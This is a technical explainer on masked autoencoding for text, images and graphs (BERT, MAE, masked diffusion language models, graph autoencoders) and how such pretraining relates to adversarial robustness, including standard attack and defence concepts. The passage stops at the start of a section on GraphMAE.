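# Masked autoencoding and adversarial robustness in images, text and graphs

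## What are masked autoencoding and adversarial robustness?

Masked autoencoding trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The training program hides part of each input, such as some words of a sentence or some squares of a photograph, and adjusts the network until it can fill in the hidden part from the rest. Adversarial robustness is a trained model's ability to keep making correct predictions when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the input to cause a mistake. In theory, masked autoencoding should make a network harder to fool, because a network that has learned to work from partial input ought to depend less on any single piece of it.

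### Autoencoders and the copying problem

An autoencoder consists of two functions that train together. The encoder turns an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, into a representation $y$. The decoder turns $y$ back into a reconstruction $z$. In the simple version that Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, took as their starting point, each function is a single layer:

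$$y = s(Wx + b), \qquad z = s(W'y + b')$$

Here $W$ and $W'$ are matrices of adjustable weights, $b$ and $b'$ are adjustable offsets, and $s$ maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts these weights and offsets to minimize the average error between $x$ and $z$, for instance the squared distance $\lVert x - z\rVert^2$. It needs no labels because the target output is the input itself.

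That is also its weakness, because if $y$ can hold as many numbers as $x$, the network can bring the error close to zero by copying the input, and a copy is no more useful than the original. The traditional remedy is a bottleneck, which makes $y$ shorter than $x$. This forces the network to discard some information, but it doesn't ensure that the network keeps the useful part.

In 2008, Vincent and colleagues damaged the input instead. Their denoising autoencoder sets a fixed fraction of the input's components, chosen at random, to 0, encodes the damaged version, and measures the error of the reconstruction against the undamaged original. Copying now reproduces the blanks, so it no longer gives a low error, and the representation can safely be longer than the input. On most of their tasks, the best networks had a first layer larger than the input, typically 2,000 units for images of 784 pixels.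 They trace denoising with autoencoders to 1987, and their contribution was to use the damage to learn a good representation rather than to clean up images for its own sake.

They tested it by stacking three such layers, training each in turn without labels, and then training the whole network on labelled examples. They compared this network with the same one trained without damage on eight classification problems, most of them variants of handwritten-digit recognition. Damage reduced the test error from 51.93% to 44.49% for rotated digits on photographic backgrounds, from 23.00% to 16.68% for upright digits on those backgrounds, and from 3.46% to 2.80% for plain digits. It made no difference for digits that were only rotated. On a task of recognising convex shapes, the error was slightly higher with damage, though the confidence intervals overlap. They applied the damage only during the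 unlabelled stage, and trained and tested the final classifiers on intact images.

### The masked objective

Masked autoencoding keeps the blanks and usually changes what counts as an error: only the hidden part enters the score, whereas the denoising autoencoder of 2008 scored the whole input. Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, set out the procedure for images in steps that carry over to other data:

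1. Draw a random mask, which marks the parts to hide. The mask ratio is the share of the input that it covers.
2. Give the encoder $f$ the visible part, $x_{\text{vis}}$, along with the positions of its pieces.
3. Give the decoder $g$ the encoder's output, with placeholders for the missing positions.
4. Compare the decoder's output with the true hidden part, $x_{\text{hid}}$, and adjust both networks to reduce the difference.

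Averaged over inputs $x$ and masks $m$, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x,m}\left[\,\lVert g(f(x_{\text{vis}})) - x_{\text{hid}}\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Squared error suits pixels. The survey *Masked Modeling for Self-supervised Representation Learning on Vision and Beyond* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same objective to any data that comes in pieces, using a comparison that fits the reconstruction target, which is what the decoder must predict. For a hidden word, the comparison usually measures how much probability the model gives to the right word. BERT is the best-known model of this kind for text, MAE for images and GraphMAE for graphs.

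Why should hiding things produce a better representation than reconstructing everything? Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, give a precise answer for a very small model, a linear autoencoder with a single hidden unit. In their artificial data every sample contains some amount of one shared signal, plus independent noise that is stronger in some coordinates than in others. Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the data and $r$ for the direction that the hidden unit picks out. Training then favours directions that make the following terms large:

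$$\text{unmasked: } r^\top \Sigma\, r \qquad\qquad \text{masked: } \rho(1-\rho)\; r^\top(\Sigma - \operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\, r$$

where $\rho$ is the mask ratio. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds each coordinate's own variance. It drops out under masking because a hidden coordinate cannot help to predict itself, which leaves only the correlations between different coordinates. Think of one pixel that flickers at random. An ordinary autoencoder lowers its error a good deal by recording the flicker, but no visible pixel carries any information about it, so a masked autoencoder gains nothing by trying. Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that, under suitably uneven noise, the masked version finds a direction aligned with the shared signal once the number of samples exceeds some fixed multiple of the number of coordinates. The unmasked version fails at every fixed multiple. With equal noise in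 all coordinates, their calculations show no such advantage.

The mask ratio also matters. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2021) illustrates this with speech. If too much of a recording is hidden, nobody could infer the missing words, but if too little is hidden, the task is too easy to require a rich model of speech. Kong and colleagues trained image models with ratios from 10% to 90% and concluded that very low and very high ratios both lead to representations of low-level detail such as texture, while capturing content such as an object's identity requires an intermediate ratio.

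### After pretraining

Masked autoencoding usually serves as pretraining, a first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a large amount of unlabelled data. A second stage adapts the encoder, usually without the decoder, to a labelled task such as telling cats from dogs. Fine-tuning continues training on the labelled examples and changes the encoder's weights. Linear probing instead freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its output, to measure how much useful information the encoder already presents in a simple form.

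The choice between freezing the encoder and fine-tuning it matters for robustness. A linear classifier on a frozen encoder inherits the encoder's sensitivities from pretraining, so an attack on it tests pretraining fairly directly. Fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken those sensitivities, so an attack on a fine-tuned model tests both pretraining and fine-tuning.

The main rival to masked pretraining is contrastive learning. It also needs no labels, but it reconstructs nothing. The program makes two altered views of the same image, for instance by cropping it in two different ways, and trains the encoder to give them similar representations while pushing the representations of other images away. Qi and Shah (2022), in *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, give the usual loss, which with one matching view is

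$$-\log \frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z,z')/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\operatorname{sim}(z,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the representations of the two views, the sum runs over $z'$ and the representations of all the other images, $\operatorname{sim}$ is a similarity score, and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near representations from far ones. The loss is small when $z$ is close to $z'$ and far from the representations of the other images.

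The designer of a contrastive method must decide in advance which alterations should make no difference. Kong and colleagues see this as an advantage in linear probing, because cropping and similar alterations encode prior knowledge about images that a random mask lacks. Li and colleagues write that contrastive methods led research on images from 2018 to 2021 and masked methods gained prominence from 2022, whereas masked prediction has been mainstream for text since 2018.

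### Graphs

Text is arranged in rows and images in grids, whereas a graph is a set of nodes with links, called edges, between some of them. For example, the nodes can be scientific papers and the edges the citations that connect them. Two tables describe a graph. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, and in a citation graph a row might list the words that occur in a paper. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere.

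A graph neural network (GNN) computes each node's representation by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours, a process known as message passing. One simple form takes an average:

$$H = \sigma\left(D^{-1}(A + I)\,X\,W\right)$$

Adding the identity matrix $I$ counts every node among its own neighbours, and $D^{-1}$ divides by the number of nodes in each neighbourhood. $W$ holds the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Take three nodes in a line, with an edge from 1 to 2 and another from 2 to 3, and a single feature per node:

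$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\ 1&0&1\\ 0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} 2\\ 4\\ 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

If we ignore $W$ and $\sigma$, node 1's new value is the average of its own value and node 2's, $(2+4)/2 = 3$. Node 2 has two neighbours, so its value becomes $(2+4+9)/3 = 5$, and node 3's becomes $(4+9)/2 = 6.5$. A second round changes node 1's value to $(3+5)/2 = 4$, which now depends partly on node 3, two steps away. This averaging helps a classifier when the graph has homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class. Otherwise it can make the classes harder to tell apart.

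Now suppose someone adds an edge between nodes 1 and 3. Every node then averages 2, 4 and 9, so all three have the value 5 after the first round. No classifier that works from these values can tell the nodes apart, even though the input features are unchanged.

### Attacks

That extra edge is an adversarial perturbation, a small change that an attacker makes to an input to cause a model to err. The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change. For images, the budget is commonly a distance $\varepsilon$, and the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image $x$, subject to $\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$. With $p = \infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. For text, the budget may be a number of words, and for graphs, a share of the edges. Methods built for images do not transfer directly to text and graphs, because words and edges do not vary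 smoothly as pixel values do, and an altered sentence has to keep its meaning.

Tiny changes to an image can be enough to change a classifier's decision because their effects add up. For example, a classifier might multiply each of 784 pixel values by a weight of either $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, add up the results, and decide by whether the total is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights can move every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total. Each change adds only 0.001, but all 784 together add 0.784.

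*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by when they happen and what the attacker knows. Evasion attacks alter the input to a trained model, while poisoning attacks interfere with training, most often by altering the data. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and can compute which changes raise the model's error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to send it queries and read the answers. Even so, recent black-box attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers may use simpler methods. In one case the report describes, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector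 had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had used techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target model computes the perturbation on a substitute model and reuses it on the target. This often works because different models tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. An adaptive attack targets the defended model itself and takes its defence into account.

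Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs that a stated attack has altered within a stated budget. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right, and an attack makes it misclassify 35 of those 90, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 55%. A better attack within the same budget might make it misclassify 80 of the 90, reducing its robust accuracy to 10%. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the strongest possible attack within that budget, and a weak attack makes any defence look good. Vassilev and colleagues report that one team used adaptive attacks to get around 13 published defences.

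### Defences

Adversarial training is the most direct defence: train on inputs that already carry the perturbations. In the formulation that Qi and Shah review, it is a contest between two optimisations,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ now for the correct label, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the classification loss. The inner part looks for the worst perturbation within the budget. A common method for it is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and, whenever a step overshoots the budget, moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. The outer part then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the perturbed input. It is not obvious that this two-step procedure makes progress on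 the whole problem, because the worst perturbation shifts as the weights change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) appeals to Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, which guarantees for smooth functions that the gradient at the worst perturbation does give a direction of improvement. Adversarial training is expensive, since every update requires a fresh attack, and it usually costs some clean accuracy.

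Purification tries to repair a possibly attacked input before it reaches the unchanged classifier. Certified robustness is a guarantee that no change within the budget can alter a given prediction. One way to obtain it is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Because this method relies on sampling, its guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

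Developers can use masking against adversarial attacks in several ways, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others. They can pretrain with masking alone, or add adversarial examples to the masked training. They can also mask inputs at test time, so that the classifier receives only part of what the attacker prepared. Or they can use a reconstruction model to purify an input by replacing suspicious parts with its own predictions.

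### Three meanings of "robust"

In papers on masked training, "robust" sometimes describes the training process rather than resistance to an attacker. It then means that the method gives similar results when the random seed or mask ratio changes, and that training does not break down halfway. Robustness in this sense has no bearing on security.

More often, robustness means tolerance of random damage. In 2008, Vincent and colleagues wanted partially destroyed inputs to "yield almost the same representation". Li and colleagues likewise write that masked modelling lets models learn robust representations, without considering an adversary. Even methods called "adversarial" may not be designed to resist attacks. Qi and Shah point out that adversarial pretraining is often meant to improve accuracy on later tasks, especially when the perturbations are applied to a network's internal features rather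 than the raw input.

Adversarial robustness is resistance to damage that an attacker chooses, and random damage is a poor substitute for testing it. If each of the 784 pixels in the earlier classifier's input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift in the total is $\sqrt{784} \times 0.001 = 0.028$. The attacker, with the same limit per pixel, shifted the total by 0.784, which is 28 times as much.

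## How does masked reconstruction work on text and images?

Masked reconstruction became a standard way to train language models in 2018, but a similarly simple version did not work well on photographs until 2021. The text and image versions share an objective but differ in how much of the input they hide and what the network has to predict.

### Hidden words: BERT

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a text encoder of the same name. The encoder is a Transformer, a network whose layers update the representation at each position through attention, which mixes in information from other positions. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000.

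Earlier language models such as OpenAI's GPT worked from left to right and predicted each token from the ones before it. Devlin and colleagues wanted to use the context on both sides, but this brings back the copying problem. If the network receives the whole sentence, information about a word spreads to its neighbours in the first layer and returns from them in the second, so the network can "predict" the word by looking it up. Hiding the word prevents this. For each training sequence, the program does the following:

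1. Select 15% of the positions at random.
2. At each selected position, put a special mask token with probability 80%, put a random token from the vocabulary with probability 10%, and otherwise leave the original token in place.
3. Run the altered sequence $\tilde{x}$ through the encoder, and convert its output at each selected position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Compare these probabilities with the original tokens and adjust the weights.

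The comparison uses cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If $S$ is the set of selected positions, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i \in S} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

A sequence of 512 tokens has about 77 selected positions, of which about 61 receive the mask token, 8 receive a random token and 8 keep their original token.

Devlin and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the sentence "my dog is hairy", where the program has selected the fourth token. The network receives "my dog is ____" 80% of the time, "my dog is apple" 10% of the time, and the unchanged sentence the other 10%. The right answer is always "hairy". A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 30,000 tokens has a loss of $-\ln(1/30{,}000) \approx 10.3$. If training raises the probability of "hairy" to 20%, the loss falls to 1.6, and at 50% it is 0.7.

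When several tokens are selected, the total loss is the sum of their individual losses. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example "the early bird catches the worm" with "early" and "worm" hidden. If the network gave the correct words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the total loss would be $0.69 + 0.22 \approx 0.92$. The network predicts each hidden word from the visible ones only, so its prediction for "early" doesn't affect its prediction for "worm".

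The mask token never appears in the text that people give to the model after pretraining. Sometimes using a random or unchanged token instead reduces this mismatch between pretraining and later use. Any ordinary-looking token might be a random replacement or one that the network has to predict, so the encoder needs a context-based representation of every token, not only the masked ones. The unchanged tokens bias the representation towards the actual word. Random replacements make up only 1.5% of all tokens, which Devlin and colleagues considered too few to harm the model's language understanding. These replacements resemble the word substitutions that attackers use against text classifiers, but are chosen at random.

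The mixture mattered less than this reasoning suggests. Devlin and colleagues compared it with mask tokens alone, keeping the rest of the design the same. On MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuned accuracy was 84.2% with the mixture and 84.3% with mask tokens alone. On finding names in text, the mixture scored 95.4 against 94.9 after fine-tuning, and 94.9 against 94.0 with a frozen encoder. They had expected the larger gap with the frozen encoder, because it cannot adjust to text without mask tokens.

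BERT's second training task was to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text. After fine-tuning, the larger BERT model scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 72.8 for GPT. BERT needed somewhat more training steps than a left-to-right model because it predicted only 15% of the tokens in each pass.

### Hidden patches: MAE

For most of the 2010s, the leading image models were convolutional networks, which process a regular grid of pixels and have no natural place for a mask token. The Vision Transformer solved this by cutting an image into square patches and treating each patch as a token. He, Chen and colleagues (2021) used the Vision Transformer to build the masked autoencoder MAE in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*.

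A standard input image measures 224 by 224 pixels. Patches 16 pixels wide fit 14 times along each side, which makes $14 \times 14 = 196$ patches. At MAE's usual mask ratio of 75%, the program hides 147 of them and keeps 49. Training then works as follows:

1. Shuffle the patches and drop the last 75%.
2. Give the encoder the 49 remaining patches, each with its position. The encoder receives no mask tokens at all.
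3. Add 147 copies of a single learned mask token to the encoder's output, put everything back in its original order, and attach positions again. Without positions, the decoder would have no way to distinguish one blank from another.
4. Let a small decoder predict the pixel values of every hidden patch.

A patch has $16 \times 16$ pixels with three colour values each, so the decoder must produce 768 numbers per patch. The loss is the average squared error over the set $M$ of hidden patches. In the better of two versions, the program first normalises each target patch $x_i$ by its own mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

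$$L = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \frac{1}{768} \left\lVert \hat{x}_i - \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} \right\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the decoder's prediction. Normalisation makes faint detail count as much as strong contrast. Pixel values of 100, 102 and 104 become $-1.22$, 0 and 1.22, and so do values of 50, 100 and 150.

After pretraining, developers discard the decoder and give the encoder whole images. MAE's encoder never processes a mask token, so it avoids BERT's mismatch in a different way. Encoding only 49 of the 196 patches also saves a lot of computation, because attention relates every patch to every other and 49 patches form only a sixteenth as many pairs. The decoder handles all 196 positions, but it needs less than a tenth of the encoder's computation per position. In one comparison, keeping mask tokens out of the encoder cut training time from 42.4 hours to 15.4.

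### What the MAE ablations found

Kaiming He and colleagues changed one design choice at a time and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their model, a large Vision Transformer, reached 82.5% when trained from scratch on the labels.

| Design | Fine-tuning (%) | Linear probing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default: 75% random masking, 8-layer decoder, plain pixels | 84.9 | 73.5 |
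| Mask tokens in the encoder | 84.2 | 59.6 |
| 1-layer decoder | 84.8 | 65.5 |
| Hiding large blocks (75%) | 82.8 | 63.9 |
| Keeping every fourth patch in a regular grid | 84.0 | 66.0 |
| No random cropping or flipping | 84.0 | 65.7 |
| Normalised pixels as target | 85.4 | 73.9 |
| Visual tokens as target | 85.3 | 71.6 |

Most of these choices barely affect fine-tuning but make a large difference to linear probing, where the encoder stays frozen. One example is the decoder's depth. The last layers of an autoencoder tend to specialise in reconstruction, which is of little use for recognising objects. A deep decoder can handle this reconstruction itself, which leaves the encoder's output more abstract. With a shallow decoder, the encoder's last layers have to specialise in reconstruction, which makes a linear classifier less accurate but matters little for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can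 retrain those layers.

Linear probing also understates MAE's performance relative to contrastive learning. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, had higher linear-probing accuracy, but MAE was more accurate once He and colleagues fine-tuned even one of the encoder's 24 layers. Fine-tuning one layer raised MAE's accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. An attack on a linear classifier over a frozen MAE encoder therefore tests a model whose clean accuracy is well below the best MAE can achieve.

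MAE depended much less than contrastive methods on altered views of each image, because a new random mask at each pass already varied the input. Without random cropping and flipping, it lost about one point of fine-tuned accuracy. Two contrastive-style methods, BYOL and SimCLR, lost 13 and 28 points when restricted to cropping alone. With a still larger network and 448-pixel images, MAE reached 87.8%, at the time the best result of any method that used only the standard ImageNet training set.

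### Why images need a higher mask ratio

BERT masks 15% of the tokens in a text, while MAE masks 75% of the patches in an image. Kaiming He and colleagues attribute this difference to redundancy. People choose words to carry meaning, so predicting even a few missing words is demanding. Neighbouring parts of a photograph resemble each other, so a network can often fill in a missing patch by extending the lines and colours around it, without recognising any object.

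If the program hides patches independently at a masking ratio of 15%, the chance that all four patches beside a hidden patch are also hidden is $0.15^4$, or about 1 in 2,000. At a ratio of 75%, the chance is $0.75^4$, or about 1 in 3.

The grid experiment supports the explanation. Grid masking also hides 75% of the image, but in a regular pattern that leaves every hidden patch touching a visible one at a side or a corner. The training loss was lower than with random masking and the reconstructions were sharper, but the representations were worse. So a high masking ratio helps only if it prevents the network from filling gaps from their surroundings. Video is even more redundant than images because successive frames are nearly identical, and *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2022) found that the best ratio for video was about 90%.

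However, the contrast between 15% and 75% exaggerates the difference between text and images. BERT's 15% was a convention, and Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* that masking 40% gave better results for models the size of the larger BERT. Even masking 80% preserved 95% of the fine-tuned performance. For MAE, any ratio from 40% to 80% worked well with fine-tuning, so 40% would have been reasonable for both kinds of data. The need for heavy masking of images is clearest in linear probing, where MAE's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 73.5% as the ratio increased to 75%.

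### Pixels, tokens or learned features

The obvious reconstruction target in text is the hidden word, but it is less clear what a network should predict for a hidden image patch. Researchers have tried three kinds of target.

BEiT, which appeared a few months before MAE, adapted the method used on text to images. A separate network, the tokeniser, assigns each patch an entry from a fixed visual vocabulary. The main network then predicts the entries for the hidden patches with cross-entropy, as BERT predicts words. PeCo kept this scheme but, according to *VikPath* (2026), trained the tokeniser to reflect how people perceive images so that the targets would carry more meaning. MAE and SimMIM predict pixels directly. SimMIM is simpler than MAE because it uses a light prediction layer instead of a decoder.

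The tokeniser that produces BEiT's visual tokens needed its own training stage on 250 million images, and running it adds about 40% of the computation of a large Vision Transformer. To test whether this was worthwhile, He and colleagues trained MAE to predict either tokens or pixels. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the large model reached 85.7% accuracy with tokens, 85.9% with normalised pixels and 85.1% with plain pixels. Tokens and normalised pixels also gave statistically indistinguishable results in detecting and outlining objects. But in BEiT's own design, replacing tokens with pixels reduced the large model's accuracy from 85.2% to 83.5%. The best target therefore depends on the rest of the method, so comparing BEiT with MAE, whether on accuracy or on how easily attackers can fool them, doesn't isolate the effect of the target.

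The third option is to predict features that a network has itself learned. In iBOT, and later in the video model V-JEPA, the targets come from a second encoder that processes the unmasked input. *Mask What Matters* (2026), which adapts V-JEPA to driving videos, sets out the arrangement. A student encoder $E_S$ processes the visible part $x_c$, and a small predictor $P$ estimates the features at the hidden positions $\pi_m$:

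$$\hat{z}_m = P(E_S(x_c),\, \pi_m)$$

Training brings $\hat{z}_m$ close to the features that the target encoder $E_T$ produces at those positions. The weights of the target encoder are a moving average of the student's,

$$\theta_T \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_T + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_S$$

with $\lambda$ close to 1, so the targets change slowly while the student learns.

A network trained to predict pixels has to reproduce details such as shadows. With learned targets, the encoder can ignore such detail, which *Mask What Matters* counts as an advantage for driving, where lighting and weather reveal little about what is on the road. The drawback is that both encoders can learn to give the same output for every input, which makes the prediction perfect but the features worthless. This collapse can't happen with pixel targets because they are fixed in advance. Methods with learned targets need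 safeguards against it, such as the slow average or an extra loss term that rewards variation.

### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

*Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes masked prediction as a popular choice for large-scale image pretraining, mainly because of its efficiency. Leading general-purpose vision encoders now combine it with other objectives. DINOv2 and DINOv3 train a network to give matching representations to different views of an image, and add a masked objective in the style of iBOT. According to *Scalable In-Domain Self-Supervised Foundation Model for Dense Representation Transfer* (2026), the masked objective improves the representations of individual patches, which helps with tasks such as labelling every region of an image. If one of these models resists an attack well, attributing that to masking requires an experiment that removes the masked objective.

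### Text encoders since 2024

Left-to-right models now dominate text generation, but encoders based on BERT remain common in systems that must classify or search large amounts of text with little compute. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, noted that encoders for search made up over half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Many of these systems still used the original BERT. Their replacement, ModernBERT, was trained on 2 trillion tokens and accepts inputs of 8,192 tokens instead of 512. Warner and colleagues dropped BERT's second task, which added computation without improving results, and raised the mask ratio to 30%. The smaller ModernBERT outscored the BERT model of similar size by 88.4 to 84.7 on GLUE and by 41.6 to 38.9 on BEIR, a set of search tasks.

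The best mask ratio for text is again in dispute. Wettig and colleagues concluded that larger models should use higher ratios. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) trained encoders of three sizes for much longer, until their scores on later tasks stopped improving, and found that the best ratio depends on the task. For the smallest model, raising the ratio from 6% to 50% lowered the GLUE score from 89.5 to 87.5 but raised the BEIR score from 43.5 to 45.0. The larger models showed the same pattern. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier result to short training runs, in which a high ratio looks better because the model learns faster. This fits Wettig and colleagues' own explanation that more masking damages the input but gives the network more predictions to learn from at each step. With enough training, the benefit of the extra predictions fades, but the input is still damaged.

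Park and colleagues' solution is to train on a mixture of sequences with 5% and 50% masking, with a separate output layer for each ratio. In their small model, this nearly matched the best single-ratio score on GLUE and slightly exceeded the best one on BEIR. The two finished UltraBERT models, which also learn from a larger encoder, each outscored the other encoders in its size group on both benchmarks.

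Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) chose a different compromise in *mmBERT*, an encoder that covers more than 1,800 languages. They lowered the masking ratio in stages from 30% to 15% and then 5%. They were able to compare ratios only in the last stage, where lower was better. Park and colleagues saw no benefit on GLUE from lowering the ratio during training. Their model scored 88.8 when the ratio fell from 50% to 6%, and 89.5 when it stayed at 6%.

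In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models on the same data to test whether encoders need masked pretraining from the start. Masked training generally produced better encoders than left-to-right training, especially for question answering and classifying whole texts. Left-to-right training learned faster at first and did as well or better at labelling individual words. For a fixed amount of computation, a left-to-right phase followed by a masked phase gave the best results. Additional masked training also improved a finished left-to-right model more than a finished masked one.

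That last finding is useful in practice because strong left-to-right models are easy to obtain. *NeoMME* (2026) lists several encoders that began as left-to-right models, including LLM2Vec and LFM2.5-Encoder. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) applies the two-phase recipe to ModernBERT. "Masked pretraining" in a recent text encoder may therefore refer only to the final phase, and tests of the original BERT may not predict how such a model behaves under attack.

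### Writing text by filling in masks

BERT can fill a few blanks but was not designed to write. Masked diffusion language models turn the same task into a way of generating text. In LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced, the mask ratio $t$ is not fixed. The program draws it afresh for each sequence, anywhere between 0 and 1, and masks each token with probability $t$. The loss is

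$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_t)\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the sequence after masking and $M$ is the set of masked positions. A heavily masked sequence contributes more terms to the sum, and dividing by $t$ compensates for that. With this weighting, the loss is an upper limit on the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the whole text. Lowering it therefore trains a proper model of language, which BERT's fixed ratio does not guarantee.

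To write an answer, the model starts from a row of mask tokens and predicts all of them at once. The program keeps the most probable predictions, masks the others again, and repeats until no masks remain. Repetition is necessary because the model predicts each token independently of the others. If two masked positions could hold either "New York" or "Los Angeles", filling both at once might produce "New Angeles". Once "New" is in place, the model can use it to predict the second word in the next round.

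LLaDA had 8 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, and performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA3 model of the same size before either was trained to follow instructions. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, returned to 8 billion parameters but used 12 trillion training tokens, about five times as many as LLaDA. Their base model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, a left-to-right model from 2024. After training to follow instructions, their model scored 67.1 on a similar set and Qwen2.5 scored 77.1. They attribute most of that gap to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 had received and their model had not, but they have not yet tested this.

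## How is masked reconstruction adapted to graphs?

Masked reconstruction took longer to succeed on graphs than on text. Until 2022, graph autoencoders classified nodes and whole graphs less accurately than contrastive methods. They caught up only after researchers changed what the decoder predicts, how it works and how training measures its error.

### What is different about a graph

BERT and MAE distinguish hidden tokens or patches by their positions. A graph's nodes are numbered arbitrarily, so only a hidden node's edges show where it is in the graph, and a node can have any number of edges.

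Edges also connect the training examples to each other. The photographs in ImageNet are separate, whereas Cora, a standard test graph, is a single graph of 2,708 scientific papers and 5,429 citations, and each paper is an example to classify. Hiding one paper's features changes the representations of all the papers near it. The neighbours' own features remain visible, and if papers tend to cite others on the same topic, a model may be able to infer most of the hidden features from them.

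In Cora, a paper's features are 1,433 numbers that record which words it contains. In ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, they are 128 continuous numbers, an average of word vectors from the title and abstract. Hou, Dong and colleagues (2022) argue in *GraphMAE* that such features carry less meaning than a missing word. They also expect low-dimensional features to make the copying problem worse, since an encoder that produces 1,024 numbers per node can easily store 128.

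The hidden part of a graph can also be harder to infer than that of an image. *RARE* (Tu, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compares a photograph of a dog with a social network. The parts of a dog have a fairly fixed arrangement, so a person can guess what belongs in a missing patch. Neighbourhoods in a social network vary far more, and two people who have never met may have many friends in common. A model therefore can't reliably infer a hidden person or friendship from its surroundings.

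Finally, the training program can hide parts of the graph by blanking out rows of the feature matrix $X$, removing edges from the adjacency matrix $A$, or doing both.

### Why early graph autoencoders trailed

The first graph autoencoders, from 2016, hid nothing. A GNN encoder turned each node $u$ into a representation $z_u$, and a decoder $h$ estimated from two representations the probability that an edge joins their nodes. In the original version, $h$ was the dot product of $z_u$ and $z_v$, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What's Behind the Mask*, write the loss as

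$$L = -\frac{1}{|E^+|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E^+}\log h(z_u,z_v)\;-\;\frac{1}{|E^-|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E^-}\log\bigl(1-h(z_u,z_v)\bigr)$$

where $E^+$ is the set of edges and $E^-$ a random sample of pairs without an edge. With a dot product, the loss falls when neighbours have similar representations and other pairs do not. That is useful for predicting missing edges and for finding clusters. It is less useful for classification, because message passing already makes neighbours similar, and the loss rewards still more of the same.

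The results on Cora were poor. A linear classifier on the frozen encoder reached 71.5%, compared with 82.3% for the contrastive method DGI. A graph convolutional network (GCN), a simple GNN that averages over neighbours, reached 81.5% when trained directly on the labels.

Some later autoencoders also reconstructed node features, but Hou and colleagues find three faults in their methods. Most gave the encoder the intact features, so it could learn to copy them. They measured reconstruction error as squared error, which suits node features badly. Many also decoded each node separately, which encourages the encoder to keep its output close to the raw input.

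Contrastive learning was also difficult on graphs, because it needs altered views that keep the meaning of the original. A cropped photograph of a cat still clearly shows a cat, but people can't tell by looking whether a citation graph keeps its meaning when a fifth of its edges are removed. The best alterations differ from graph to graph, and researchers found them by trial and error. A working autoencoder would avoid this problem because it needs no altered views.

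### GraphMAE

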